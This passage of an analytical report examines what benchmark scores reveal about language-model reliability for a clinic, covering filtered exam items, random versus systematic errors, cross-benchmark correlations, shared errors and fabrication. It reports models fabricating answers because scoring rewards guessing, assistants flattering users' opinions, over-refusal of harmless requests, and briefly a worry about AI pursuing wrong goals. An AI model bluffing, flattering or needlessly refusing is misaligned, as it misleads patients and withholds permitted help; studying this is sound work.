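These failure rates don't apply to easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose the questions partly because models sometimes failed them. In May and June 2026, they tried each candidate seed four times on each of five models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a seed only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. Each seed also had to be easy to explain, solvable by ordinary people without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail.

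The effect of such a filter is easy to work out. Suppose that all five models have the same chance of error on a question:

| Chance of error per attempt | Chance that the question survives |
|---|---|
| 10% | 88% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A question that models get wrong one time in ten is over forty times as likely to end up in the exam as one they get wrong one time in a thousand. So although Astra fails 7.6% of the exam's families, its failure rate would probably be a good deal lower on similar families built from randomly selected easy questions. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many questions the filter rejected and how often today's models get those wrong.

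The results still have some value despite the filter. Kelly and colleagues used it to remove questions that models had already mastered, since a test on which every model scores 100% can't be used to rank them. Several of the models they went on to test are newer than the five that picked the questions, so it is informative that they still fail at some of the same kinds of task half a year later. But the filter couldn't pick out questions that only the newer models get wrong, so the exam may miss some of their weaknesses.

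The filtering may also be slightly unfair to some companies' models. Two of the five filtering models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, the questions would be somewhat harder for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although a gap as large as the one between 92.4% and 73.7% probably has other causes as well.

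For a similar reason, the exam can't show whether models still lack a range of easy tasks they do without error, as Zhou and colleagues found in 2024. If today's models do have such a range, it would consist largely of questions that Kelly and colleagues threw out.

Kaggle, the Google-owned site that hosts the exam, is also running a competition until 15 December for everyday questions that leading models still get wrong. The competition should turn up interesting failures, but estimating a general error rate from the winning entries would repeat the same mistake on a larger scale.

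### How people did on the same questions

People get some of these easy tasks wrong. Faisal reports that four people independently answered the seed questions, and that every question in the final set had a correct answer from at least three of them. Their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%.

That is lower than the 96% to 98% that the top five models got on a single attempt, though the models' figure also includes the variations. If 90.8% is the average for the final seeds, at least one person got the answer wrong on more than a third of them. Some of those mistakes may come from ambiguous questions, since two careful people could disagree about which mugs are at the front of a picture. Others were probably due to carelessness, which is common when people answer hundreds of trivial questions in a row.

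The human figure is for one attempt, so it can't be compared directly with the models' scores on whole families. A person who made mistakes at random on 9.2% of attempts would pass only about 21% of the families, which would put them near the bottom of the 18 models. People are probably less erratic than that. Someone who has counted the mugs correctly can usually do it again, and someone who misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again, so human errors must cluster to some extent too. Finding out how people compare with the models would require testing the same people several times.

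The selection also favours people, because every question had to be one that most of the raters got right and a model had got wrong at least once. One could equally build an exam from tasks that models always get right and people sometimes get wrong, such as copying out forty phone numbers or spotting a repeated word on page nine of a contract, and people would then look less reliable than the models.

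The exam shows that a model can reach a very high score and still sometimes fail at tasks most people would expect it to do every time. It doesn't show that the best models are less reliable than people on simple tasks. A receptionist's colleagues know she might miscount tablets at the end of a long shift, but they may not think to check the counting of a model that has just explained a rare kidney disease.

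### Random and systematic errors

Asking the same question many times also shows what kind of error a model is making. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's errors into two parts, using an old idea from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

On a multiple-choice question, bias is a model's tendency to pick one particular wrong answer, and variance is its tendency to pick different answers on different attempts. Error-incoherence, the paper's term for the share of total error that comes from variance, is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if its mistakes are nearly all random.

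One way to put numbers on this is to compare how often the model picks each option with how often it should, which is always for the right one and never for the others. Bias² is the sum of the squared differences. Variance is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. Suppose a model picks the right answer 70% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 30%. Bias² is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, variance is 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42, and variance makes up 70% of the total. With more errors, the balance shifts:

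| Right answer | Same wrong answer | Bias² | Variance | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.98 | 0.42 | 30% |
| 3% | 97% | 1.88 | 0.06 | 3% |

The bottom row resembles GPT-5.2's results on the physics question with the faulty translation, if it chose the same wrong answer each time.

The two kinds of error need different remedies. If the clinic's software asked the model five times and sent the patient the most common answer, a question with a 70% success rate would come out right 84% of the time. A question with a 30% success rate would come out right only 16% of the time, because the vote would favour the model's most common mistake. Disagreement between attempts is also a useful warning. Four attempts at the 70% question would disagree about three times in four, and the software could then pass the message to a nurse. On a question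 like the one in the bottom row, all four attempts would give the same wrong answer 89% of the time, and nobody would notice the error.

*The Hot Mess of AI* is mainly about a larger worry, that a very capable AI system might consistently pursue the wrong goal. Such failures would be mostly bias, while failures that are mostly variance would look more like industrial accidents. The title comes from Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 suggestion that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour can be explained by a single goal. In a simplified artificial setting, the paper found that variance came to dominate the errors as models grew larger. This is weak evidence about commercial models, but if the same held for them, the errors left in the best ones would be increasingly hard to reproduce. A clinic might report a bad answer to its vendor, only for the vendor to get a correct one when it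 tried the model.

Whether an error counts as random also depends on what stays the same between attempts. A model might get one wording of a question right every time and another wrong every time. The clinic's patients would experience this as erratic, since each of them picks her own words and sends the message once. Setting the temperature to zero wouldn't help, because it only removes randomness from the model's choice of words, and the patients' wording would still vary. The families in Humanity's First Exam are useful here because they vary the question as well as repeating it.

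### A repeated test for the clinic

The clinic can build a small version from its own messages. A nurse picks 100 that she could answer without looking anything up, such as which day to stop eating before a morning blood test, or how many 5 mg tablets make 20 mg. She should pick them before seeing how any model answers, because otherwise the result will have the same bias as the seeds. She then writes three variations of each, changing the wording, the day or the strength of the tablet, and the clinic runs all 400 through the vendor's product four times, with the instructions that patients would get.

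Questions are worth repeating because a single attempt can easily miss an occasional error. If the model gets a question wrong 30% of the time, one attempt has a 30% chance of exposing the problem and four attempts have a 76% chance. When the model makes errors in a family of questions, the nurse can check whether the same mistake recurs and whether it occurs with a particular phrase, drug or type of calculation.

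However, repeats are a poor substitute for new questions. Suppose the clinic can mark 1,000 answers and the true error rate is 3%. If it uses 1,000 different questions, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points. If it asks 250 questions four times each, and the model's errors are entirely systematic, the repeats add nothing and the standard error is about 1.1 points. A reasonable compromise is to ask most questions once and repeat a smaller set. Calling the model safe would take many more answers than most people expect.

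## Checking whether skill in one subject carries over to others

Answering patients' messages takes skills that the Spanish exams barely test, such as judging how urgent a message is, working out what a vague sentence means and following the clinic's rules. Anyone who trusts a high score assumes that a test-taker with the knowledge also has these skills. A century of research supports that assumption for people, but researchers have only recently begun to check it for models.

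### Why one test can stand in for another

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern in many populations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single dimension typically explains 40–60% of the differences between people's scores.

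Researchers find that dimension with principal component analysis, which looks for the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as possible. If every pair of tests has the same correlation, the share it captures is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

Here k is the number of tests and r is the correlation. Five tests with a correlation of 0.4 give 2.6/5, or 52%.

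A correlation also shows how far an employer can trust a guess about an untested skill. Suppose exam scores correlate at 0.5 with skill at judging urgency. Doctors who score two standard deviations above average on the exam will be, on average, one standard deviation above average at judging urgency, but about one in eight of them will be worse at it than the average doctor. So the exam helps, but a careful employer would still ask about urgent cases at the interview.

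Psychologists disagree about why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Spearman attributed this to a general mental energy, while others have argued that different tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller processes. An employer can use test scores without settling this, as long as the applicant resembles the people whose scores the researchers studied.

### Models that do well on one test do well on others

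Models show the same pattern, often more strongly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) rank the models that took them. The median correlation between the rankings from two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

Krakauer found that one dimension explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, which implies an average correlation between benchmarks of about 0.88. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covered 156 models and ten benchmarks, one dimension explained 75%. Two earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73.

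This is why it makes sense to combine benchmarks into a single index, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does with 41 of them. Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is from the models tested on several, so it can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same one.

Model rankings also tend to stay much the same when the questions change, as they did when researchers rebuilt well-known image-recognition tests. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that none of the top 13 models moved more than one place on one of the new tests, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports similar stability on other image collections.

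Language models' rankings are less consistent from one test to another. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 fairly small models on 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better roughly 76% of the time.

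Two of the 24 benchmarks were medical, and their agreement with each other was 0.62. They agreed slightly more with the physics, chemistry and biology tests, at 0.67, but only at 0.41 with tests of language understanding, which a clinic also needs. At that level, when two models are compared, the model that scores higher on a medical test is also better at understanding language about 70% of the time.

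Zhang and colleagues then gave every model the same practice on each benchmark before testing it. Average agreement rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Much of the earlier disagreement had apparently come from differences in how well each model had been prepared for each test. This is encouraging for a company that plans to train a model further for its own purposes. A clinic that buys a finished product should pay more attention to the lower figure from before the practice, although none of these models is as large as those that lead the rankings today.

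### Safety and written answers

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including many that concern safety. For ordinary abilities, models' rankings on reasoning tests agreed with their rankings on knowledge tests about as well as with their rankings on other reasoning tests, which is what the clinic would hope to find.

For safety, by contrast, two benchmarks that supposedly tested the same aspect, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to be worse at answering harmless ones that merely sounded dangerous. A clinic needs a model that won't help someone plan an overdose but will tell a parent how much paracetamol is too much. A single overall safety score could hide a failure at either.

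Desai and colleagues also found that whether two benchmarks used the same format was a better predictor of how well their rankings agreed than whether they tested the same thing. Benchmarks on which models write freely and another model marks the answers largely formed their own group. So a high score on one multiple-choice exam may be a better guide to a multiple-choice exam in another subject than to the written replies that patients will get. The marking may explain part of this, since one model's biases could affect every benchmark it marks.

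### What the correlations leave out

A correlation across models can be high simply because the models come from different years. Here are eight imaginary ones:

| | Exam scores | Quality of replies to patients |
|---|---|---|
| Four old models | 40, 40, 50, 50 | 40, 50, 40, 50 |
| Four new models | 85, 85, 95, 95 | 85, 95, 85, 95 |

Across all eight models, the correlation between exam scores and reply quality is 0.95, but among the four new models it is zero. Two of the new models scored 95 on the exam, yet one writes better replies than the other. A clinic choosing between new models would therefore learn nothing about their replies from the exam. Similarly, schoolchildren's shoe sizes correlate with their reading because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons.

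Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in age will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Krakauer split the models by period and compared them on four benchmarks. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation was 0.90 and one dimension explained 92% of the variation. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, the figures were 0.43 and 64%. This might mean that models have become more specialised, but a group of four provides very little evidence.

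Even a perfect correlation would show only which model is better, not whether it is good enough. Paul's *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* describes a software-repair test on which scores fell from 93.9% to 77.8% in a harder new version, while the ranking stayed the same.

Another problem is that all these correlations come from skills somebody thought worth testing. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two reasons why benchmark scores might rise together, both of which would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once to please their customers.

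Epoch found some evidence for the contingent world. After removing the main dimension, which accounted for about half the variation, it found a weaker one that separated models good at long computer tasks from models good at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic's Claude models were at one end, so Epoch called this dimension "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and its models hadn't become exceptional at maths as a side effect. But the second dimension was only borderline significant, and Epoch calls the evidence weak.

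If skill carries over between subjects on its own, a model that improves at medical exams should also get better at noticing when a patient has left out something important. Otherwise, it will only get better at this if somebody works on it, and developers have less reason to do that when no popular benchmark tests it.

### The jagged frontier

People who study AI often call this unevenness "jagged". The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023). According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the experiment found that AI substantially improved performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that seemed similar. The frontier is the boundary between what a model can do well and what it can't, and it is jagged because it doesn't follow people's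 idea of which tasks are harder. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) attributes the related term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

The experiment tested people working with AI, so it is more relevant to a clinic than a test of a model alone. A consultant who could see that a task was beyond the model would have ignored its advice and done no worse than before, so the harm probably came from people trusting the model on tasks it couldn't do. The models of 2023 are out of date, and today's models will fail at different tasks, but a clinic's staff could make the same kind of mistake with a newer model.

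*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* describes models' errors as local and hard to see. A model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other reported kinds of unevenness, including larger models that do worse than smaller ones on certain tests and models that become less accurate when they reason for longer. A vendor who turns up the reasoning setting to improve an exam score therefore can't assume that the model will also do better on other tasks.

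*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated several AI systems' abilities on eight dimensions. The systems differed in overall level but had similar strengths and weaknesses. They were strongest in areas such as general knowledge and language, and among their weakest were planning actions and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. Exams mostly test knowledge and language, not the planning needed to help a patient stop one tablet before a procedure, take another on the day and restart the first afterwards.

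Models can be uneven across skills and still have highly correlated scores, because correlations depend on the differences between models. If every model is worse at planning than at recalling knowledge by about the same amount, the model with the most knowledge will also be the best planner, and the correlation will be high. The clinic would see the weakness only if it looked at each skill separately, and switching to another vendor might not help.

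Total scores can hide such differences even within a single test. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a popular benchmark covering 57 subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a simple average over questions, law counts nearly six times as much as chemistry, so a model could raise its total score by getting better at law even if it got noticeably worse at chemistry.

### A gap that closed in eight months

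ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading models scored under 1%. Paul gives a score of 0.37%, compared with 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series. The high score on the earlier test was therefore not evidence of a general talent for puzzles. The ARC-AGI-3 scores may soon be out of date, as lists of what models can't do quickly are.

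By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. The ARC Prize verified the 100% score, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Either figure is a huge improvement in eight months, and ARC-AGI-3 is no longer a good example of something AI can't do. But the two setups differed by 30 points, which shows how much a score can depend on the software around a model. That gives the clinic another reason to ask for results from the exact product it would use.

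It is harder to tell whether the new skill carries over to anything else. ARC-AGI-3 was well known, and developers had good reason to work on it. In the same month, Astra still gave some wrong answers in 7.6% of the question families in Humanity's First Exam. If a vendor reports that its model has overcome a well-known weakness, the clinic can believe the report and still not know what lesser-known weaknesses the model has.

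### What people expect after seeing one answer

Unevenness would do less harm if people could guess where a model would fail. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such guesses. They asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples from 79 kinds of task, including law, medicine and logic puzzles.

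For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their minds. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, wouldn't affect what they expected in arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore focused the survey on pairs where people were likely to revise their estimates, and trained a small language model called BERT to predict when they would. BERT predicted more revisions after a wrong answer than after a correct one. For example, it predicted that seeing a model fail a very easy question would make people doubt it on a hard one, while seeing it get the easy question right would change little. An examiner who uses the Rasch model reasons in much the same way.

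Assuming that skill in one subject carries over to others can make a better model more dangerous to use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second model is at least as good as the first in every subject. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets 100 correct answers and no wrong ones. If the same user sees the second model solve an advanced problem and trusts it with all 300 questions, the 100 basic calculus answers will be wrong.

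Vafa and colleagues tested real models by scoring people's estimated beliefs against each model's actual answers. If b is the belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will be right, a correct answer earns b points and a wrong one earns α × (1 − b). The weight α is larger when mistakes do more harm. Someone who weighs mistakes this way should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α). If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, that threshold is 95%.

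These are the results for four of the eight models, as a share of the maximum score:

| Model | Threshold 50% | Threshold 90% | Threshold 95% | Threshold 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, ranked first when mistakes carried a small penalty and last when they carried the largest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the strongest models after a short interaction.

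The reversal is smaller than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. A score of 0.379 means people would have given GPT-4 a little over a 60% chance of answering correctly on questions it got wrong, and the figure for Alpaca is almost the same. The calculation used 500 pairs of questions, so the small difference between the models could be luck. Dividing by the maximum score also removes most of the credit GPT-4 should get for making fewer mistakes. A clinic choosing between the two would still have been better off with GPT-4.

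People were overconfident about every model, which is a more serious problem than the ranking. For instance, Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about David Hume's theory of morality, which made participants more confident that it could tell right from wrong in simple situations. It then failed to identify which of two characters had done something clearly wrong, the one who had stabbed somebody or the one who had taken away a child's games as a punishment.

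No leading model would make that mistake now, and people may have learned to judge models better since 2024. Participants also saw only one answer before revising their estimates, whereas the clinic's doctors could look at hundreds. But people can make the same sort of guess from a vendor's exam score. Someone who hears that a model got 99.5% on a medical exam will expect it to correctly answer a question about when to take an antibiotic, and may not check.

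### Mistakes that models share

The clinic could have a second company's model check the first, but this will catch fewer mistakes if the two models tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on over 14,000 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

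Models from the same company agreed more often. But Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting them. If a clinic used those two models to check each other, comparing their answers would almost never reveal a mistake that both had made. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after the researchers allowed for company and size.

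Some of this agreement is weak evidence about models in particular, because certain wrong answers tempt anyone. In the Spanish exams, models' wrong choices matched the candidates' most common wrong answers about as often. Kim and colleagues didn't compare models with people, so their figures don't show that models share more errors than doctors do.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often models fail on the same question, whether or not they give the same answer. Across 15 models that were current in mid-2026, the average correlation between one model being wrong and another being wrong was 0.46 on a mixture of older benchmarks. If each model has a chance p of being wrong and the correlation is ρ, then:

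chance that both are wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

For two models that are each wrong 5% of the time, this gives:

| Second opinion | Chance that both are wrong |
|---|---|
| From a source whose mistakes are unrelated | 0.25% |
| From another model, with a correlation of 0.46 | 2.4% |
| From the same model, if it always repeats its mistakes | 5% |

A second model would therefore be right on about half of the questions the first got wrong. That is useful, but far below the 95% the clinic might have expected.

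Adding more models helps less than the correlations between pairs of models suggest. Chen gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations had predicted 2.3%. With so few problems, the true figure could be from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Every model failed on the same 12.7% of graduate-level science questions when they were asked without answer options, which is also how patients ask questions.

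Voting has similar limits. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) combined 15 models by taking their most common answer, which was correct 84.3% of the time. The best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. The weaker models must have lowered the vote's accuracy somewhat, so a vote among three equally good models might do better.

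Shared errors also affect tests in which one model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that models marking less accurate models gave them inflated scores, because the markers accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. If the clinic uses a model to mark its trial, a doctor should mark a sample of the same replies to see how many mistakes the model missed.

### The same mistake in every clinic

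Suppose 1,000 clinics each get ten questions a week about a certain drug. If their doctors answer independently and are wrong 1% of the time, about 100 answers a week will be wrong. Now suppose all the clinics use one model, which has a 1% chance of having learned something false about the drug and repeats whatever it learned. The expected number of wrong answers is still 100 a week, but there is a 99% chance that none are wrong and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are.

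A patient who doubts one doctor can ask another, and a pharmacist may question a strange prescription. These checks help because the second person usually doesn't share the first one's mistake. They work badly if the first doctor, the second clinic and the pharmacy all use the same model, because the patient may get the same wrong answer three times and conclude that it must be right.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by 20 firms, each of which interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75 to the 20th power). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Part of that increase is reasonable, since some applicants are less suitable and every firm should rank them low. But an applicant whom the models misjudged would have had few other chances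 of an interview.

People in the same profession can make the same mistakes too. For decades, doctors worldwide told patients that stress and acid caused stomach ulcers, when most ulcers came from a bacterium or from painkillers. It took years to change what doctors taught and prescribed. Once someone noticed an error in a model, the vendor could correct it for every clinic in a single update, after checking that the fix didn't break anything else. Before signing a contract, the clinic should ask how to report a wrong answer and whether the vendor will warn it when another clinic finds one.

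## Checking what the model does when it does not know

A wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. The vendor's model answered all 839 exam questions and got 795 right and 44 wrong. It would have scored the same 95% if it had left those 44 blank or said "I don't know", because an evaluator who marks answers only as right or wrong gives no credit for any of these. A buyer who sees only the percentage therefore can't tell whether the model left questions blank or answered them wrongly.

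If the clinic received 1,000 messages about as hard for the model as the exam, a model that flagged questions it could not answer would pass about 50 to a nurse, while one that always answered would send about 50 patients wrong advice.

Right-or-wrong marking gives a higher score to a model that guesses when it does not know the answer than to one that leaves the question blank, even though the guesser is less reliable. Suppose two models each know the answers to 90 of 100 four-option questions. One leaves the other ten blank and scores 90%. The other picks at random on those ten, gets two or three right, and scores 92% or 93%. A clinic that chose between them by score would buy the model that guesses.

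A fabrication is a false statement that a model invents and presents as fact. Most researchers call it a "hallucination". Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026), in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, cite a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent use of that word. Two vendors who quote a "hallucination rate" may therefore have counted different things.

### When a guess pays

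Examiners can discourage guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, where t is a level of confidence that the examiner chooses. If a test-taker has a chance p of being right, the average gain from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

When p equals t, the two parts cancel and the gain is zero. Answering gains points on average when p is higher and loses them when p is lower, so the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right is above t.

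| Confidence needed (t) | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 point |
| 50% | 1 point |
| 75% | 3 points |
| 90% | 9 points |
| 95% | 19 points |

With a penalty of 19 points for each wrong answer, the vendor's model would have scored 795 − 44 × 19 = −41. If it had left the same 44 questions blank, it would have scored 795. Judging the model on the −41 would be unfair, because nobody had told it about such a penalty, but the gap shows how much a clinic that cares mainly about avoiding errors can miss if it looks only at the percentage.

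The Spanish medical exam gives 3 points for a correct answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one, so guessing raises a candidate's expected score only if her chance of being right is above 25%. Each question has four options, so picking at random gains nothing on average. But if she can rule out one option, her chance rises to one in three, and guessing gains an average of 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1, or a third of a point. If she can rule out two, it gains a full point on average.

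A sensible candidate therefore answers whenever she knows anything relevant. The penalty stops blind guessers from gaining an advantage, which is probably all the examiners want, but the scoring still rewards partly informed guesses that no doctor should give a patient. The penalty also hardly affects the best scores. The top model got 202 of the 203 medical questions right and scored 605 points. It would have scored 606 if it had left the question it missed blank.

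### Why training produces fabrications

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers tried to explain why models give wrong answers instead of admitting they don't know, and why further training hasn't stopped this.

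Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. By comparing writing with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid, they show that even a model that had read only true statements would generally write some false ones.

Imagine a pile of statements in which half come from the training text, all of them true, and half are random but plausible errors. Any language model can be used to sort the pile, by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. A model that rarely wrote errors would give them very little probability, so it would sort well. It follows that if a model sorts badly, it must also write errors. Roughly:

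share of errors in writing ≥ 2 × share of errors in sorting

The full formula subtracts two corrections. The first is the number of valid replies divided by the number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so this correction is about half a percentage point. The second measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small.

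Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can only guess when it sorts true dates from false ones, and it gets half of them wrong. Unless a pretrained model's probabilities are badly off, the rate at which it writes wrong dates is at least about twice its error rate at sorting them. It will therefore nearly always write a wrong date for such a person.

Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how many facts are like this. Suppose a birdwatcher writes down 100 sightings, and 20 of them are the only sighting of their species. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not on the list is then about 20%. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, which many documents mention.

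For the clinic, common medical facts are therefore the safest. Thousands of documents give the usual adult dose of paracetamol, but very few give the dose of an uncommon drug for a child with kidney disease. The clinic's Christmas opening hours may not appear in the training text, so the vendor has to supply them.

Some errors have other causes. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, though the correct answer is one. Models handle text in chunks rather than letters, which makes counting letters harder, but DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, solved the problem by spelling out the word. Such reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

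### How exams keep the habit going

After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still fabricate after this stage because developers judge them mainly on tests that reward guessing. They compare models with students, who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. Students learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, but Kalai and colleagues describe models as "always in 'test-taking' mode".

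"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) reviews ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but its marking guide suggests that saying "I don't know" may earn fewer points than a fair answer containing fabrications.

A better test for fabrication wouldn't be enough, on this view, because a developer whose model abstained more would gain on that test and lose on the others. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose adding penalties to the popular benchmarks themselves and stating the threshold in the instructions for each question. (They use the formula given above, although the paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

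Stating the confidence threshold for answering matters because a hidden penalty for errors would favour a model that answers readily when the penalty is small and one that often abstains when it is large. If the instructions state the threshold, one model can do well at every level by answering more questions at 50% than at 90%. Evaluators can then check whether its behaviour changes with the threshold.

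Kalai and colleagues support their argument about pretraining with proofs, but their argument about exams has weaker support. They show that the usual tests reward guessing, and it is plausible that developers respond to this, but they didn't train one model under the old scoring and another under the new to see which fabricated less.

A rival explanation is training from human feedback, described by Müller and colleagues, in which people rate a model's replies and the developer trains the model to earn higher ratings. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, and a study of five commercial assistants found that all of them tended to flatter their users' opinions. Changing the exams wouldn't fix this. A model could pass a test with heavy penalties for wrong answers and still give up a correct answer when a patient insisted that her cold needed antibiotics.

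### Whether fabrication is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues think fabrication is avoidable once developers go beyond pretraining. A program with a database of checked answers and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never fabricate, but it would be poor at conversation.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) argues that fabrication is mathematically inevitable. One of its proofs numbers all possible models and all possible questions. It defines the "true" answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once.

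The proof is less alarming than it sounds because it defines the correct answers so that each model gets some wrong. It therefore doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about medicine. It also counts any reply other than the correct one as a hallucination, so "I don't know" would normally count as one. A second proof concerns whether a given program will eventually stop running, which no program can always determine, but it allows only yes or no as a reply.

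Mohsin and colleagues also point out that a model of limited size can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. This is surely right, and it is true of doctors too. Every model therefore has gaps, but it can still decline to answer questions that fall in them, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

### Fabrication rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* provides current figures. Artificial Analysis is a company that tests AI models, and this benchmark asks for facts from business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences. It has two main measures besides accuracy:

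- The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Declining costs nothing. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, so answering pays at any confidence above 50%.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model didn't get right, which also includes those it declined or answered only partly.

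On the second measure, a hallucination rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half of the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of its answers are false.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference between those figures is the share of wrong answers, 12%. The model declined or partly answered the other 9% or so. Its hallucination rate must therefore be about 57% (51% to 63%, allowing for rounding), which means that even the most knowledgeable model in the test gave a wrong answer more often than not when it lacked the right one.

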